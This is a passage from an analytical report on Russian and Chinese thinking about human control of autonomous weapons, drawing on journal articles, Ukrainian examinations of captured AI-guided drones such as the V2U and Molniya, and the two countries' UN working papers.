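Russia also assigns responsibility for an attack whether or not a person approved it individually. Under the 2025 wording, the official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible. In the example, that is whoever sent the munition to look for tanks, even if he never sees the tank it finds. Vadim Kozyulin, a consultant to the PIR Center, a Russian research organisation, argued much the same at a seminar in April 2026. He said people must answer for everything AI systems do because people retain "indirect control" over them (PIR Center, 2026).

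The concept may be stricter than the diplomatic paper. But if it required a person to approve every attack, Russia's diplomats could have answered critics most easily by quoting that requirement, and they gave only the concept's title. This is some evidence that the concept contains no such rule, but not strong evidence, because Russia opposes new binding restrictions and its diplomats may not have wanted to give other states strict wording to copy into a treaty. In a June 2026 paper, the Russian Federation (2026) referred readers to the 2025 text for its principles, so the looser wording is still Russia's stated position.

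A Russian officer, Alexander Osadchuk, has gone much further and ruled out ever giving AI the right to use weapons. "We will never be able to trust this to artificial intelligence," he told Zvezda television, the state news agency TASS reported in August 2023. Osadchuk, who headed the ministry's Main Directorate for Innovative Development, was happy for AI to identify things and advise commanders.

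Taken literally, Osadchuk's promise forbids the jammed munition from attacking a tank that nobody has seen. It is also clearer than the Pentagon's assurance, which covers only "critical operational decisions". But designers don't take their requirements from television interviews, and a lawyer could argue that the decision to use the weapon was made at launch. The ministry hasn't published an order that puts Osadchuk's "never" into effect, though one may exist.

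The Russian wording of 2025 and the American directive are more alike than is popularly claimed. Neither rules out a weapon that attacks without anyone approving the particular target. They differ more clearly in procedure, because the Russian paper mentions testing and trained operators but no equivalent of the Pentagon's review by senior officials.

### Automation and "intellectualization"

Two Russian terms are central to the journal debate. Zysk says *avtomatizatsiya*, or automation, covers automated, remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons. *Intellektualizatsiya*, usually translated as "intellectualization", means adding machine learning and related techniques.

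Russia inherited a great deal of automation from the Soviet Union. Soviet officers thought about computers mainly in terms of the ASU, an automated command and control system that helps a headquarters plan and manage its forces. Puranen and Kukkola describe the most developed ASUs as expert systems, which apply rules that specialists wrote in advance. An air defence system of this kind might rank incoming aircraft by speed and distance and assign each to the nearest battery. Nadibaidze pointed out that such systems do not learn.

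Zysk gives several examples of weapons and command systems that can operate automatically. The Granit anti-ship missile had what she calls AI algorithms in its on-board computer. The Don-2N radar near Moscow detects nuclear warheads, passes the information to anti-missile launchers and offers options for action. Perimetr is a system for commanding nuclear forces.

Don-2N and Perimetr were built for nuclear war rather than tactical combat. They complicate the part of the popular claim that reserves larger decisions for people. Automating warnings and communications doesn't give a machine the decision to launch, but the Russian military has never confined automation to the tactical level. Bendett thinks Russia will probably also apply AI to the command and use of its nuclear forces.

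Russian writers complain that their colleagues use these words loosely. In an April 2021 article in Military Thought, the main journal of the Russian General Staff, Vasily Burenok objected to a "fashionable tendency" to call anything with a simple algorithm AI. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviewed the article for the NATO Defense College. Burenok considers a system intelligent only if it can decide under great uncertainty, with incomplete information and in situations its programmers did not foresee. It must also learn and adapt, if necessary by rewriting its own software.

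By that standard, the loitering munition may not be intelligent, because its software learned to recognise tanks before launch and learns nothing more during its twenty minutes in the air. It is intellectualized by Zysk's definition, because it uses machine learning. Neither label indicates whether someone approves the attack. A landmine contains no AI but explodes without anyone's approval, and a drone with excellent AI may be built to attack only when its operator approves. A Russian officer could therefore oppose "intellectualized" weapons as unpredictable and still want automated ones that attack without approval.

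Zysk reports that the Russian military dictionary defines AI as a complex of cybernetic devices that replace human intellectual activity, and lists automatically creating and issuing commands among AI's tasks. This adds to the confusion, because the commands could be orders to fire or orders to a supply truck.

### Burenok on weapons and commanders

Burenok, a retired major general, was president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences when Fink wrote. He had earlier headed a Defence Ministry institute that studies which weapons the armed forces should develop and buy. Fink ranks him among the few Russians who had written seriously and comprehensively about military AI.

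He argued that it is easier to build weapons run by algorithms than to automate the command of troops, because a weapon has a much narrower task. Combat situations do not repeat, so nobody can write algorithms for every decision a commander might face. He concluded that, for now, automation can only prepare information for the commander, who makes the decisions.

This is a technical argument for roughly the division of labour that Western officials describe, in which machines handle more of the weapon's functions and people keep command. But because it rests on what machines can do, its case for keeping people in charge weakens as machines improve. It also leaves open who should approve an attack.

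Burenok expected AI to control drone swarms that could destroy or disable enemy equipment. He also listed the world's priorities for military AI, which included software that ranks targets and adjusts plans in real time. One unsolved problem he named was communication in ordinary language, so that a machine could understand an informal command from someone whose life is in danger. An army needs this only if people will still give machines orders during combat.

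He ended by warning that letting a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is "a very risky path", with consequences that nobody yet fully understands. This seems at odds with his definition of an intelligent system, which includes the ability to improve its own software. He may have wanted machines to learn between missions, with engineers checking the result, but that would be a considerable restriction. The warning also barely applies to a munition with fixed software that attacks whatever it identifies as a tank.

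Others in the same journal were less hesitant about machines that learn. Three months earlier, Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitskiy, the head of the General Staff Academy, had recommended AI "capable of self-learning" for uses ranging from intelligence and weapons management to strategic forecasting and decision-making. He did not distinguish between tactical and strategic uses. Puranen and Kukkola also cite him and later writers for the estimate that AI might make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective. A risk of malfunction will probably not deter an officer who believes even the lower figure.

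### Robots that choose their own targets

The Russian writing closest to the popular claim is about robots. Puranen and Kukkola describe a prediction that robots will fill the land, air, sea and space, citing sources that include Kulakov, Miroshnichenko and Telen'ga (2020). Under this prediction, the most advanced robots will be fully autonomous, adapt to circumstances and resist enemy attempts to manipulate them. In Puranen and Kukkola's summary of this literature, future robots differ from older ones because they can choose a target, act on it independently and work in groups.

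These writers seem to expect weapons with a human out of the loop. A robot that chooses a target could still need permission to fire, but they describe robots that also act on that choice independently, which probably means no permission is needed. It is harder to say whether they want such weapons. The advantages they describe include fewer casualties and less need for costly equipment and human specialists. Remote control would also save lives, but it needs trained operators, and an autonomous robot may not. An army short of trained people therefore has a reason to prefer autonomy even when nobody is jamming the link.

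Other Russian authors are more cautious. Denis Galkin and Andrei Stepanov wrote about the safety of military AI in 2021, in the same issue of Military Thought as Burenok. Roman Durnev and two colleagues argued in 2023 that Russia needed to assess the risks of AI. Puranen and Kukkola cite both articles for the view that autonomous combat robots will take 10 to 15 years to develop, and that humanlike "terminators" are not a serious prospect. The robots would then arrive between 2031 and 2038, counting from the articles' publication dates. That is well before the 2050s, when Hu and Sun expect small Chinese swarms to operate increasingly outside human control.

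Some of the warnings came from people who advise the ministry on what to buy, so their doubts may count for more than a philosopher's. Durnev had written an article on "smart weapons" with Burenok in 2018, and his 2023 article appeared in the journal of the academy that Burenok headed. But a forecast that autonomous combat robots are 10 to 15 years away gives little reassurance about simpler weapons that attack without human control. A drone that dives on a vehicle it recognises is far easier to build than a ground robot that can fight its way through a town.

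A writer can believe that AI lacks a conscience and still want Russia to develop it for military use, so these authors do not divide into supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. In 2024 Buravlev and Vetoshkin argued in the Russian journal Armament and Economics that AI cannot replace the human intellect, which has a moral and ethical side as well as the ability to learn and reason. Puranen and Kukkola cite the same article for the view that Russia must develop military AI despite the risk of an arms race, because falling behind would threaten its security.

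Lieutenant General Serzhantov and two other officers published what may be a more influential article in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine began. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) printed a translation, "Transforming the Content of War", and its editors found that the article reflected much of the thinking among Russian military writers. Puranen and Kukkola list it among the sources for the claim that AI can make decisions in the uncertainty of war. Burenok wanted true AI to have this ability but thought nobody had yet automated the command of troops.

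### Who makes the final decision, and when

Bendett finds from Russian statements and journals that officials and some experts disagree. Ministry officials maintain that the human commander always makes the final decision, with AI collecting and analysing data for him. Some Russian experts think that their armed forces intend to move completely from human to machine decisions, and that robots will eventually make the decisions in combat. In 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, predicted that robots would replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively.

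Most of this disagreement arises because the statements refer to different periods. In his CNAS report, Bendett found that Russian military thinking keeps humans "firmly in the loop" in the near term but expects technology to replace them in the long term. An official describing today and an expert describing 2040 can therefore both be right. Because Osadchuk said "never", his statement still conflicts with the long-term expectation.

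Bendett also describes an arrangement between the two, in which people would mainly watch the battlefield, analyse what the robots had decided and monitor the issuing of attack commands as weapons become more intelligent. This is a human on the loop only if the person monitoring the commands can stop them. Bendett doubts that human operators will always make the correct final decision as combat speeds up, and the earlier example of an operator with less than a second per picture supports his doubt.

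Zysk reports that President Vladimir Putin described the most effective weapons as those that act fast and "almost automatically", and called for many kinds of AI-enabled uncrewed vehicles for reconnaissance, strikes and other missions. "Almost" could mean that an operator still has to approve an attack, or only that someone orders the launch. Either way, his praise gives industry a reason to build such weapons, whatever the concept says about human control.

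Some Russian military academics argue that machines can't take over command. They reason that engineers train a neural network on expert knowledge, official documents and manuals, so it will propose the kinds of solutions already found there. It would not produce the desperate or ingenious plans that people come up with under stress. A commander, by contrast, draws on a lifetime of experience that "does not fit into any computer program in principle".

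The argument applies better to commanders than to drones, because a munition does not need to be ingenious. But a drone also performs worse when it meets something outside its training, such as an excavator under a camouflage net, which a person familiar with building sites may recognise at once. The Russian objection to replacing generals with machines is therefore also a modest argument for letting an operator look at the drone's images.

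None of these statements shows what Russian units do, and Bendett warns that the more detailed debate is probably no longer public. He found little open discussion in 2023 of generative AI or of rapid advances in training neural networks, though the armed forces follow both closely. Puranen and Kukkola add that the scholars' debates do not fully match how the ministry prepares for war. While the scholars wrote about conflicts decided by information, the armed forces kept buying weapons for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence.

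### How the two countries' writing compares

Puranen and Kukkola wanted to know whether Russian and Chinese writers share a "paradigm of warfare", meaning a common idea of what war is like and what makes an army powerful. For Russia they searched a database of military periodicals for articles from January 2014 to October 2024, and added foreign policy journals, official documents and speeches. For China they used books, academic articles, military magazines and newspapers from the same years. They coded what the authors wrote about AI, grouped the passages by theme, and condensed the themes into "core assumptions":

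| Subject | Russian assumptions | Chinese assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Robots will fill the battlefield | Uncrewed and autonomous weapons will do more of the fighting |
| Command | AI will make command systems intelligent | AI will transform the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons |
| Organisation | None | Units will become mixed, flexible groups of people and machines |
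| Information and the mind | Information superiority decides wars | The contest moves to the mind, and the side that thinks faster wins |
| Beyond the battlefield | AI affects nuclear deterrence; it is also part of Russia's sovereignty as a great power | AI helps to wage war by economic, cyber and psychological means |
| Military power | AI changes its quality; it also offers a cheap, indirect answer to a stronger enemy | AI transforms its nature and lets China overtake the United States |

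That makes seven Russian assumptions and six Chinese ones. Puranen and Kukkola concluded that the two countries' views are close but that they don't share a paradigm. Chinese writers expect AI to change the whole form of war, while Russian writers mostly see it as an important new tool and fit it into older ideas about deterrence and information.

On human control, Russian and Chinese authors differ most over AI's role in command. Russian authors generally give AI a supporting role at headquarters and do not typically endorse merging people with machines. Chinese authors look forward to "hybrid intelligence", which combines the commander's reasoning with the software's output. This might make it difficult to tell afterwards whether the commander or the software chose a target.

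Russian and Chinese views on weapons are more alike. Writers in both countries expect machines to be cheaper than crewed weapons and free of fear, tiredness and anger. Chinese writers add that an army can copy a fully autonomous weapon's software into the next one instead of training another operator. This is an argument for removing the operator altogether, as is the Russian hope of replacing specialists.

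Puranen and Kukkola did not count how many authors held each view, so an assumption they list as common could come from many articles or only a few. Condensing ten years of argument into thirteen statements also hides dissent, and none of them covers whether a person must approve an attack. According to Puranen and Kukkola, the Party and the PLA leadership define the main features of China's "form of warfare", whereas Russian military theorists use more varied and contested terms. A Chinese author who writes that war is becoming intelligentized is therefore repeating the official view, while a Russian author's prediction of autonomous robots may be only his own.

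### One claim about two countries

The popular claim that Russia and China favour tactical weapons without human control is true only if it holds for both countries. Suppose an analyst thinks it 60 per cent likely to hold for each. If the two cases were independent, the chance that it holds for both would be only 36 per cent. The two armies watch the same wars and fear the same opponent, so the cases aren't fully independent and the right figure lies between 36 and 60 per cent. That is lower than the figure for either country alone, but people who make the claim about both seldom lower their confidence to match.

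Evidence about one country is also weak evidence about the other. The argument about the Communist Party's distrust of junior officers concerns the PLA, and the Russian journals have no equivalent of the Chinese slogan that humans plan and AI executes. Likewise, Osadchuk's "never" does not constrain Chinese drone designers.

Russian and Chinese motives may differ too. Puranen and Kukkola found that Chinese scholars treat AI mainly as a chance to overtake the United States, while Russian scholars see it more as a threat. Bendett concludes that the further Russia believes it has fallen behind the West, the more risk it may accept in deploying AI. Russia would be accepting that risk out of fear rather than preference, and its approach could change if the fear did.

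Part of what the Russian and Chinese literatures share comes from the United States. Writers in both countries use American command networks as a benchmark, and Puranen and Kukkola expect that a change in American views would change Russian and Chinese ones. Burenok's survey of foreign work on AI discussed American projects and programmes but no specific Chinese developments, although he named China as a competitor. If Russian and Chinese officers expect machines to take over more of the fighting partly because they have read American plans for this, their expectation is poor evidence that they differ from the Americans.

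## Russian AI-guided drones in the war against Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the only large source of combat evidence on Russian or Chinese military AI, because Ukrainians keep recovering Russian weapons and publish some of what they find inside. They have fairly good evidence that Russia has launched armed drones that nobody could control after take-off, but weaker evidence that these drones chose their own targets.

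### Early robots

In 2018 Russia tested the Uran-9, a remotely controlled tracked robot with a cannon and anti-tank missiles, in Syria. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, reported that its operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. They had to stay within a few hundred metres of it when it was among buildings.

A newer robot, Marker, got better publicity. In early 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, promised that it would autonomously recognise and destroy American and German tanks in the Donbas, but no kill was confirmed.

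Kronshtadt, a Russian drone manufacturer, had been promoting drone swarms since 2021. Bondar's (2026) study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found no verifiable evidence that Russia had fielded them. Bondar reasons that Russia readily tries unfinished systems in combat, so it would probably have tried these swarms if they had got past the design stage.

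### What jamming does to the operator

The Uran-9's radio link failed without much enemy interference. In Ukraine, both armies deliberately disrupt such links. If jamming cuts the link to a drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour when it is 500 metres from its target, the operator can neither see nor steer for the last 20 seconds of flight, even if doctrine requires human control. The drone will then probably miss unless its software completes the attack.

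This explains why both sides want software that can steer a drone. It doesn't explain why anyone would let the software choose the target, because there are several ways round a jammer and most of them keep a person in charge of that choice:

| Answer to jamming | Who chooses the target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Control through a fibre-optic cable | The operator, who can steer until impact | The cable's weight cuts range and payload |
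| Radio signals relayed from drone to drone | The operator, as long as the network holds | The drones still emit signals |
| Terminal guidance | The operator, before the link fails | The drone must first get close enough to see the target |
| Search by the drone itself | The software, within limits that people set before launch | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Russia has used drones controlled through fibre-optic cable on a large scale. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for ISW, Stepanenko (2025) wrote that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both struggled with image recognition in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic drones instead. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested image recognition for almost two years still called it "raw" in May 2025, and said that the cameras on small drones couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres. Stepanenko concluded that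 neither army was using AI-guided drones at scale by early June 2025.

Russia's mass production of fibre-optic drones is evidence against a general Russian preference for weapons without human control, because an army that wanted to remove the operator would have little reason to build so many drones designed to keep the operator connected. This evidence does not show what Russia accepts at ranges where a cable is impractical.

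### What wreckage can prove

Most of the recent Russian cases involve the same small computer, made by the American company Nvidia. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists it in the V2U and Molniya drones, the S-71M cruise missile and a version of the Shahed. Nvidia sells the computer to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. It does not sell it in Russia, but resellers there do.

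Such a computer can recognise a vehicle in a camera picture. It can also compare the ground below with stored photographs to guide the drone when satellite navigation fails. A drone that uses its computer only to navigate may be flying to a spot that an officer marked on a map. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, notes that American Tomahawk missiles were already matching images of the terrain in the 1980s.

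Investigators can learn more from a missing radio, since nobody can approve or stop an attack by a drone that can't receive messages. Even then, someone may have picked the target before launch, as happens with a missile fired at a bridge. To show that the drone chose its own target, an investigator would also need to find mission instructions that left the choice open and software trained on types of target.

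Almost all of this evidence comes through Ukraine, which wants air defences and tighter controls on electronics and can use reports of autonomous Russian weapons to argue for both. Russian manufacturers also have a reason to exaggerate, because they want orders. But the Ukrainian statements vary a lot in how much they claim. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026), which announced the discovery in the S-71M, said only that the computer "may indicate" the use of AI, although the agency could easily have claimed more.

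### Lancet

The Lancet is a loitering munition from ZALA Aero, a company linked to the Kalashnikov arms group. According to Stepanenko, it was the first Russian drone with machine vision, which was introduced in the second half of 2023. Machine vision here means that the drone stores an image of a target and follows the target even if it moves.

The Lancet drone did not always hit the target it had locked onto. In footage from January 2024, one locked onto an armoured vehicle but turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Western experts soon questioned how automated the weapon was.

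Later reports say that an upgraded Lancet has better sensors and more training data, and that it has struck particular weak points on vehicles. ZALA Aero also says that a Lancet hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Bondar thinks these features point towards supervised autonomy, roughly a human on the loop. But Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS that the manoeuvres in the film of the naval strike looked as if a person was steering. I would give this more weight than most Ukrainian statements about Russian drones, because it plays down the threat.

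A Lancet operator said in an interview that during the final approach he can switch on an AI aid called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". The target has already been chosen by then. Usually, a reconnaissance drone finds it, people at a ground station select it, and the station sends its position and picture to the munition. This is terminal guidance with a human in the loop, and none of these sources documents a Lancet that chose its own target.

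The Lancet has also become less important. Bondar cites reports that Russia launched about 400 in September 2025, compared with some 2,200 of the much cheaper Molniya-2. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* (2026) found that Ukrainian interceptor drones had significantly blunted attacks by both by the summer of 2026.

### The V2U and its missing modem

Ukrainian military intelligence published its examination of the V2U in June 2025, when Russian forces were using the drone on the Sumy front. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency as saying that the drone's key feature was the ability "to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025) carried the same statement, so both reports rely on one source.

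Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* concluded more cautiously from the same hardware that the camera and computer could support such a search if the makers had trained the software effectively. The hardware does not show whether they did, and there is no sales brochure to check. In August 2025 Fakty's *Розвідник з ШІ* reported, citing the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, that the drone's developer and manufacturer were unknown.

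The first V2Us that Ukraine captured had a mobile-network modem. According to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026), it used a Ukrainian operator's SIM card and let a pilot fly the drone remotely. In September 2025 Beskrestnov wrote that he had just examined his third V2U without a modem or any other communication link. Bondar reports the same about drones recovered in October and November. Militarnyi still listed a two-way link in November 2026, so either both versions are in use or it was repeating an early description.

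The missing modem is probably the most informative Russian evidence on human control. A V2U without a modem has no operator after launch, even where there is no jamming. Its designers gave up human intervention in advance for every flight, whereas the munition in the earlier example lost its operator only because the enemy jammed it.

The modem may have been removed for practical reasons, since Ukraine can block a connection that runs over its own phone network and a drone that transmits can give away its position. The removal therefore isn't evidence that Russia regards operators as a nuisance. Still, somebody in the Russian system was willing to do without them altogether, not just when a link is jammed. A drone with no receiver also fails to meet Russia's own 2025 recommendation about switching weapons off. If it also selects its targets, using it contradicts Osadchuk's promise that Russia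 would never entrust the use of weapons to AI.

It is less certain whether the V2U selects its own targets. Stepanenko, writing before that name was in general use, describes what appears to be the same drone. It reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets itself and needs no operator to authorise the strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six. Stepanenko calls these test configurations, despite the numbers launched.

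On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian expert saw six of the drones with wings of different colours. Bondar suggests that the colours let the drones recognise one another without radio, but says this is an inference.

She also recounts a reported attack from the same month, in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If that account is right, it is the clearest case in the war of machines choosing a target. But V2Us captured in June and July 2025 still had modems, so a pilot could have seen the crowd on his screen and sent the drones there. It also isn't clear how observers on the ground knew the planned route.

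Beskrestnov has also said that V2Us attacked crowds at a market. Russian pilots have attacked civilians with drones they were steering themselves, so his account doesn't show that software picked the market. Bondar concludes overall that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and that level of confidence seems about right.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented attack involves a different drone, the Molniya, a cheap aircraft that Russian volunteers developed in garages before the state paid for mass production. Bondar says all mass-produced versions have simple terminal guidance. The operator locks onto a target, and the drone keeps following it if the link fails. The software tracks a moving object that stands out from its background, but does not identify what the object is.

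In 2026 a version with a camera and an Nvidia computer, but no antenna, appeared over the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials date the first tests to May. On 3 July, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) quoted Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the defence minister, as saying the Russians were deploying this version "en masse".

Three days later, one of about six such drones flew towards a petrol station. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

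Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that, according to investigators, people had programmed the drone to fly to that particular station and then pick its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. The Russians had not encrypted the drone's computer, so Ukrainian experts could examine its stored pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object its makers had trained it to attack. Bondar told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

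Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the article. The independent confirmation therefore covers the hardware in similar drones, but readers have to trust Ukrainian officials about the code and the mission.

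Even if they are right about everything, it is debatable whether the machine chose the target. If a person programmed the drone to attack that one petrol station, he arguably chose the target and left the software to decide which part of it to hit. The station's pumps and tanks may well count as a specific group of targets under the American directive. Militarnyi, however, reports that the operators designated "an area or target". If they gave the drone only an area, the software selected the target.

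The software also did not select the three victims as targets. They died because the drone flew into a wall. An operator with a working camera might have pulled up in time, so the lack of a link to the operator may well have caused their deaths, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates with no view of its surroundings could have crashed in the same way.

Jamming only partly explains the design. Propane tanks don't move, so an officer could have picked one from a photograph before launch and loaded its picture. Russia instead seems to have set the software to recognise propane tanks in general. It may have been testing software it wants to use later against moving targets. Kramer reports that the reasons for choosing such targets are unclear.

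Local defences give one reason to believe the Ukrainian account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, defences in Zaporizhzhia now include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Nets stop any drone, but nobody would put up such sheeting to fool a human pilot who has a map, so the officials responsible evidently believe what they told the newspaper.

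Ukraine has also begun to shoot these drones down. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported the first confirmed interception on 9 July. In late October, UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* cited a claim by Beskrestnov, now advising the president, that Ukraine was detecting dozens a day around Zaporizhzhia. If he is right, Russia is no longer just experimenting with them. Two dozen a day would be about 720 a month, or roughly a third of the Molniya-2 launches reported for the whole front in September 2025.

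That condition is very uncertain because so much of the evidence comes from one man, Beskrestnov. The third V2U without a modem, the market attacks, the "mass deployment" in July and the dozens a day in October are all his claims, however many outlets repeat them. He examines wreckage himself and has been right about the general direction, but he also advises a government at war.

Russia still uses piloted drones. UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* describes a larger model that sends digital video back to its operator. In early November, Ukrainian drones destroyed a five-storey building from which Russians had been directing Molniya strikes. The attack suggests a reason for autonomy besides jamming, since drones that fly without pilots leave the enemy no pilots or control posts to bomb.

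### Shahed and Geran

Shaheds are Iranian-designed long-range attack drones, and Russia calls its own versions Geran. The basic model flies to coordinates that a person enters before launch, so it isn't an autonomous weapon.

A newer version of Russia's Shahed drone may be able to choose its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence examined one that came down in the Sumy region in June 2025 and found an infrared camera and an Nvidia computer. According to *Ukraine's intelligence reveals stuffing of modernized Russian Shahed with camera and AI* (Oleniak, 2025), this equipment allows the drone to recognise targets independently, navigate by the terrain or act as a scout. Only the first of these would involve choosing what to attack. Militarnyi says the computer was used for "terminal guidance or automatic target selection", which leaves it unclear whether the drone chooses its own targets.

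Either AI or cameras and radio links can explain precise strikes on Kyiv, so the strikes alone don't show whether the drones acted without human control. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) attributes them to networks that link long-range drones by radio. If such a network carries video to an operator and commands back, a human can be in the loop even over a city far behind the front. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said in early December 2026 that Gerans with AI were also attacking Kyiv, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since the same drone can have AI and a radio link.

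At the end of September 2026, a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. It is hard to tell whether software or a pilot watching live video guided the drone. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, says that the jet-powered Geran-4 has machine vision and can recognise and track objects, but he also cautions that the extent of Russia's use of AI is hard to assess, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. Beskrestnov says that in another attack, a drone launched from Crimea found its target in a Ukrainian port by itself. The article doesn't name the drone's model or explain how he knows.

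Some Russian drones may also be able to select targets without a neural network, a kind of autonomy that has received little attention. In its announcement about the S-71M, Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia had begun fitting some Geran-2s with a sensor that homes in on the emissions of air defence radars. A drone that flies to an area and dives on whichever radar it detects there has selected its own target, much as Israel's Harpy could in the 1990s. The agency didn't say whether Russian crews assign a particular radar beforehand.

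None of these sources documents a Shahed or Geran attack in which the machine demonstrably chose the target, or says how many of the drones carry the computer. Lee says that Russia wants to build AI into more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027, but that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Stepanenko attributed weak recognition partly to the fact that in 2025 Russia still lacked a counterpart to Ukraine's Delta system, which collects the battlefield footage that such software learns from.

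### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has gone at least as far as Russia, and apparently did so first. Janes reported in June 2024 that Ukrainian drones were finishing attacks on targets an operator had already selected. In the same year, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. This was a one-off test, and the account comes from the manufacturer. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. By May 2026, however, Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards "a rough target area" more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets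 there, according to a Janes expert in Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea.

On this description, the Hornet leaves more of the choice to software than the drone that flew to a named petrol station. Ukraine's defence ministry says drones of this kind use AI because of Russian jamming (Konyk, 2026, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*). Russian doctrine can't be the main cause, because two armies with different governments, allies and military traditions have taken much the same step within about a year of each other. Russian engineers would have faced jamming even if the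 Kremlin had never adopted its 2022 concept.

Russia might have done this anyway. The comparison can't rule that out, because Russia has had no recent war on this scale without heavy jamming. Ukrainians also have doubts about how much autonomy to give drones. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects drones to keep human operators in the short and medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may make an error and threaten civilians or its own side. He would have the operator bring the drone to the target area and let it search only there, which still leaves the final choice of target to the drone.

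## What China and Russia have told the United Nations

China and Russia both endorse human control of weapons in the papers their diplomats submit to the United Nations, and neither has told the UN that it wants weapons without such control. China proposes to ban some autonomous weapons, but its ban would not cover the drone that hit the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia. Russia opposes any new ban.

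### A group that decides by consensus

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. A group of government experts has led the talks since 2017, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. In 2023 the treaty's members asked this group to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the rules would be binding.

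The treaty has 128 members and decides by consensus, so one country can block something that the other 127 want. If Russia is certain to block a new treaty, China can support it with little risk of ever having to obey it. A government's objections are therefore usually more informative than its endorsements, although a government can also stay silent and let another object.

### China's five traits

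China set out its proposal in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). States would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

- Lethality means that the weapon has "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
- Autonomy means "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
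- Impossibility of termination means that "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
- Indiscriminate killing means that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution means that the device learns from its surroundings by itself and expands its functions "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China proposes to prohibit weapons with "all of the five characteristics". The third version of the loitering munition from the opening section, which attacks alone once a jammer has cut its link, compares with the Chinese list as follows:

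| Trait | Does the jammed munition have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Its warhead can destroy a tank |
| Autonomy | Arguably | Nobody can intervene once the link fails, but the operator could before that |
| Impossibility of termination | Arguably | Nobody can stop it during the jamming, but the link may return, and the flight ends after twenty minutes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | It looks only for tanks, and only in one area |
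| Evolution | No | Its software learned to recognise tanks before launch and doesn't change in flight |

The munition clearly lacks the last two traits, so the ban would not cover it. Removing its radio, as was done with the later V2Us, would give it more of the second and third traits but would not affect the fourth and fifth. If it sometimes mistook excavators for tanks, it would be a bad weapon and perhaps an unlawful one, but the ban would not cover it, because it would still be searching for tanks.

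China's description of acceptable weapons is much stricter. They may be highly autonomous, but they "are always under human control" and people can suspend them "at any time". Nobody can suspend the jammed munition, so it doesn't meet this description either. The munition, which is roughly what Western officials worry about, therefore fits neither of the two categories China recommends for autonomous weapons.

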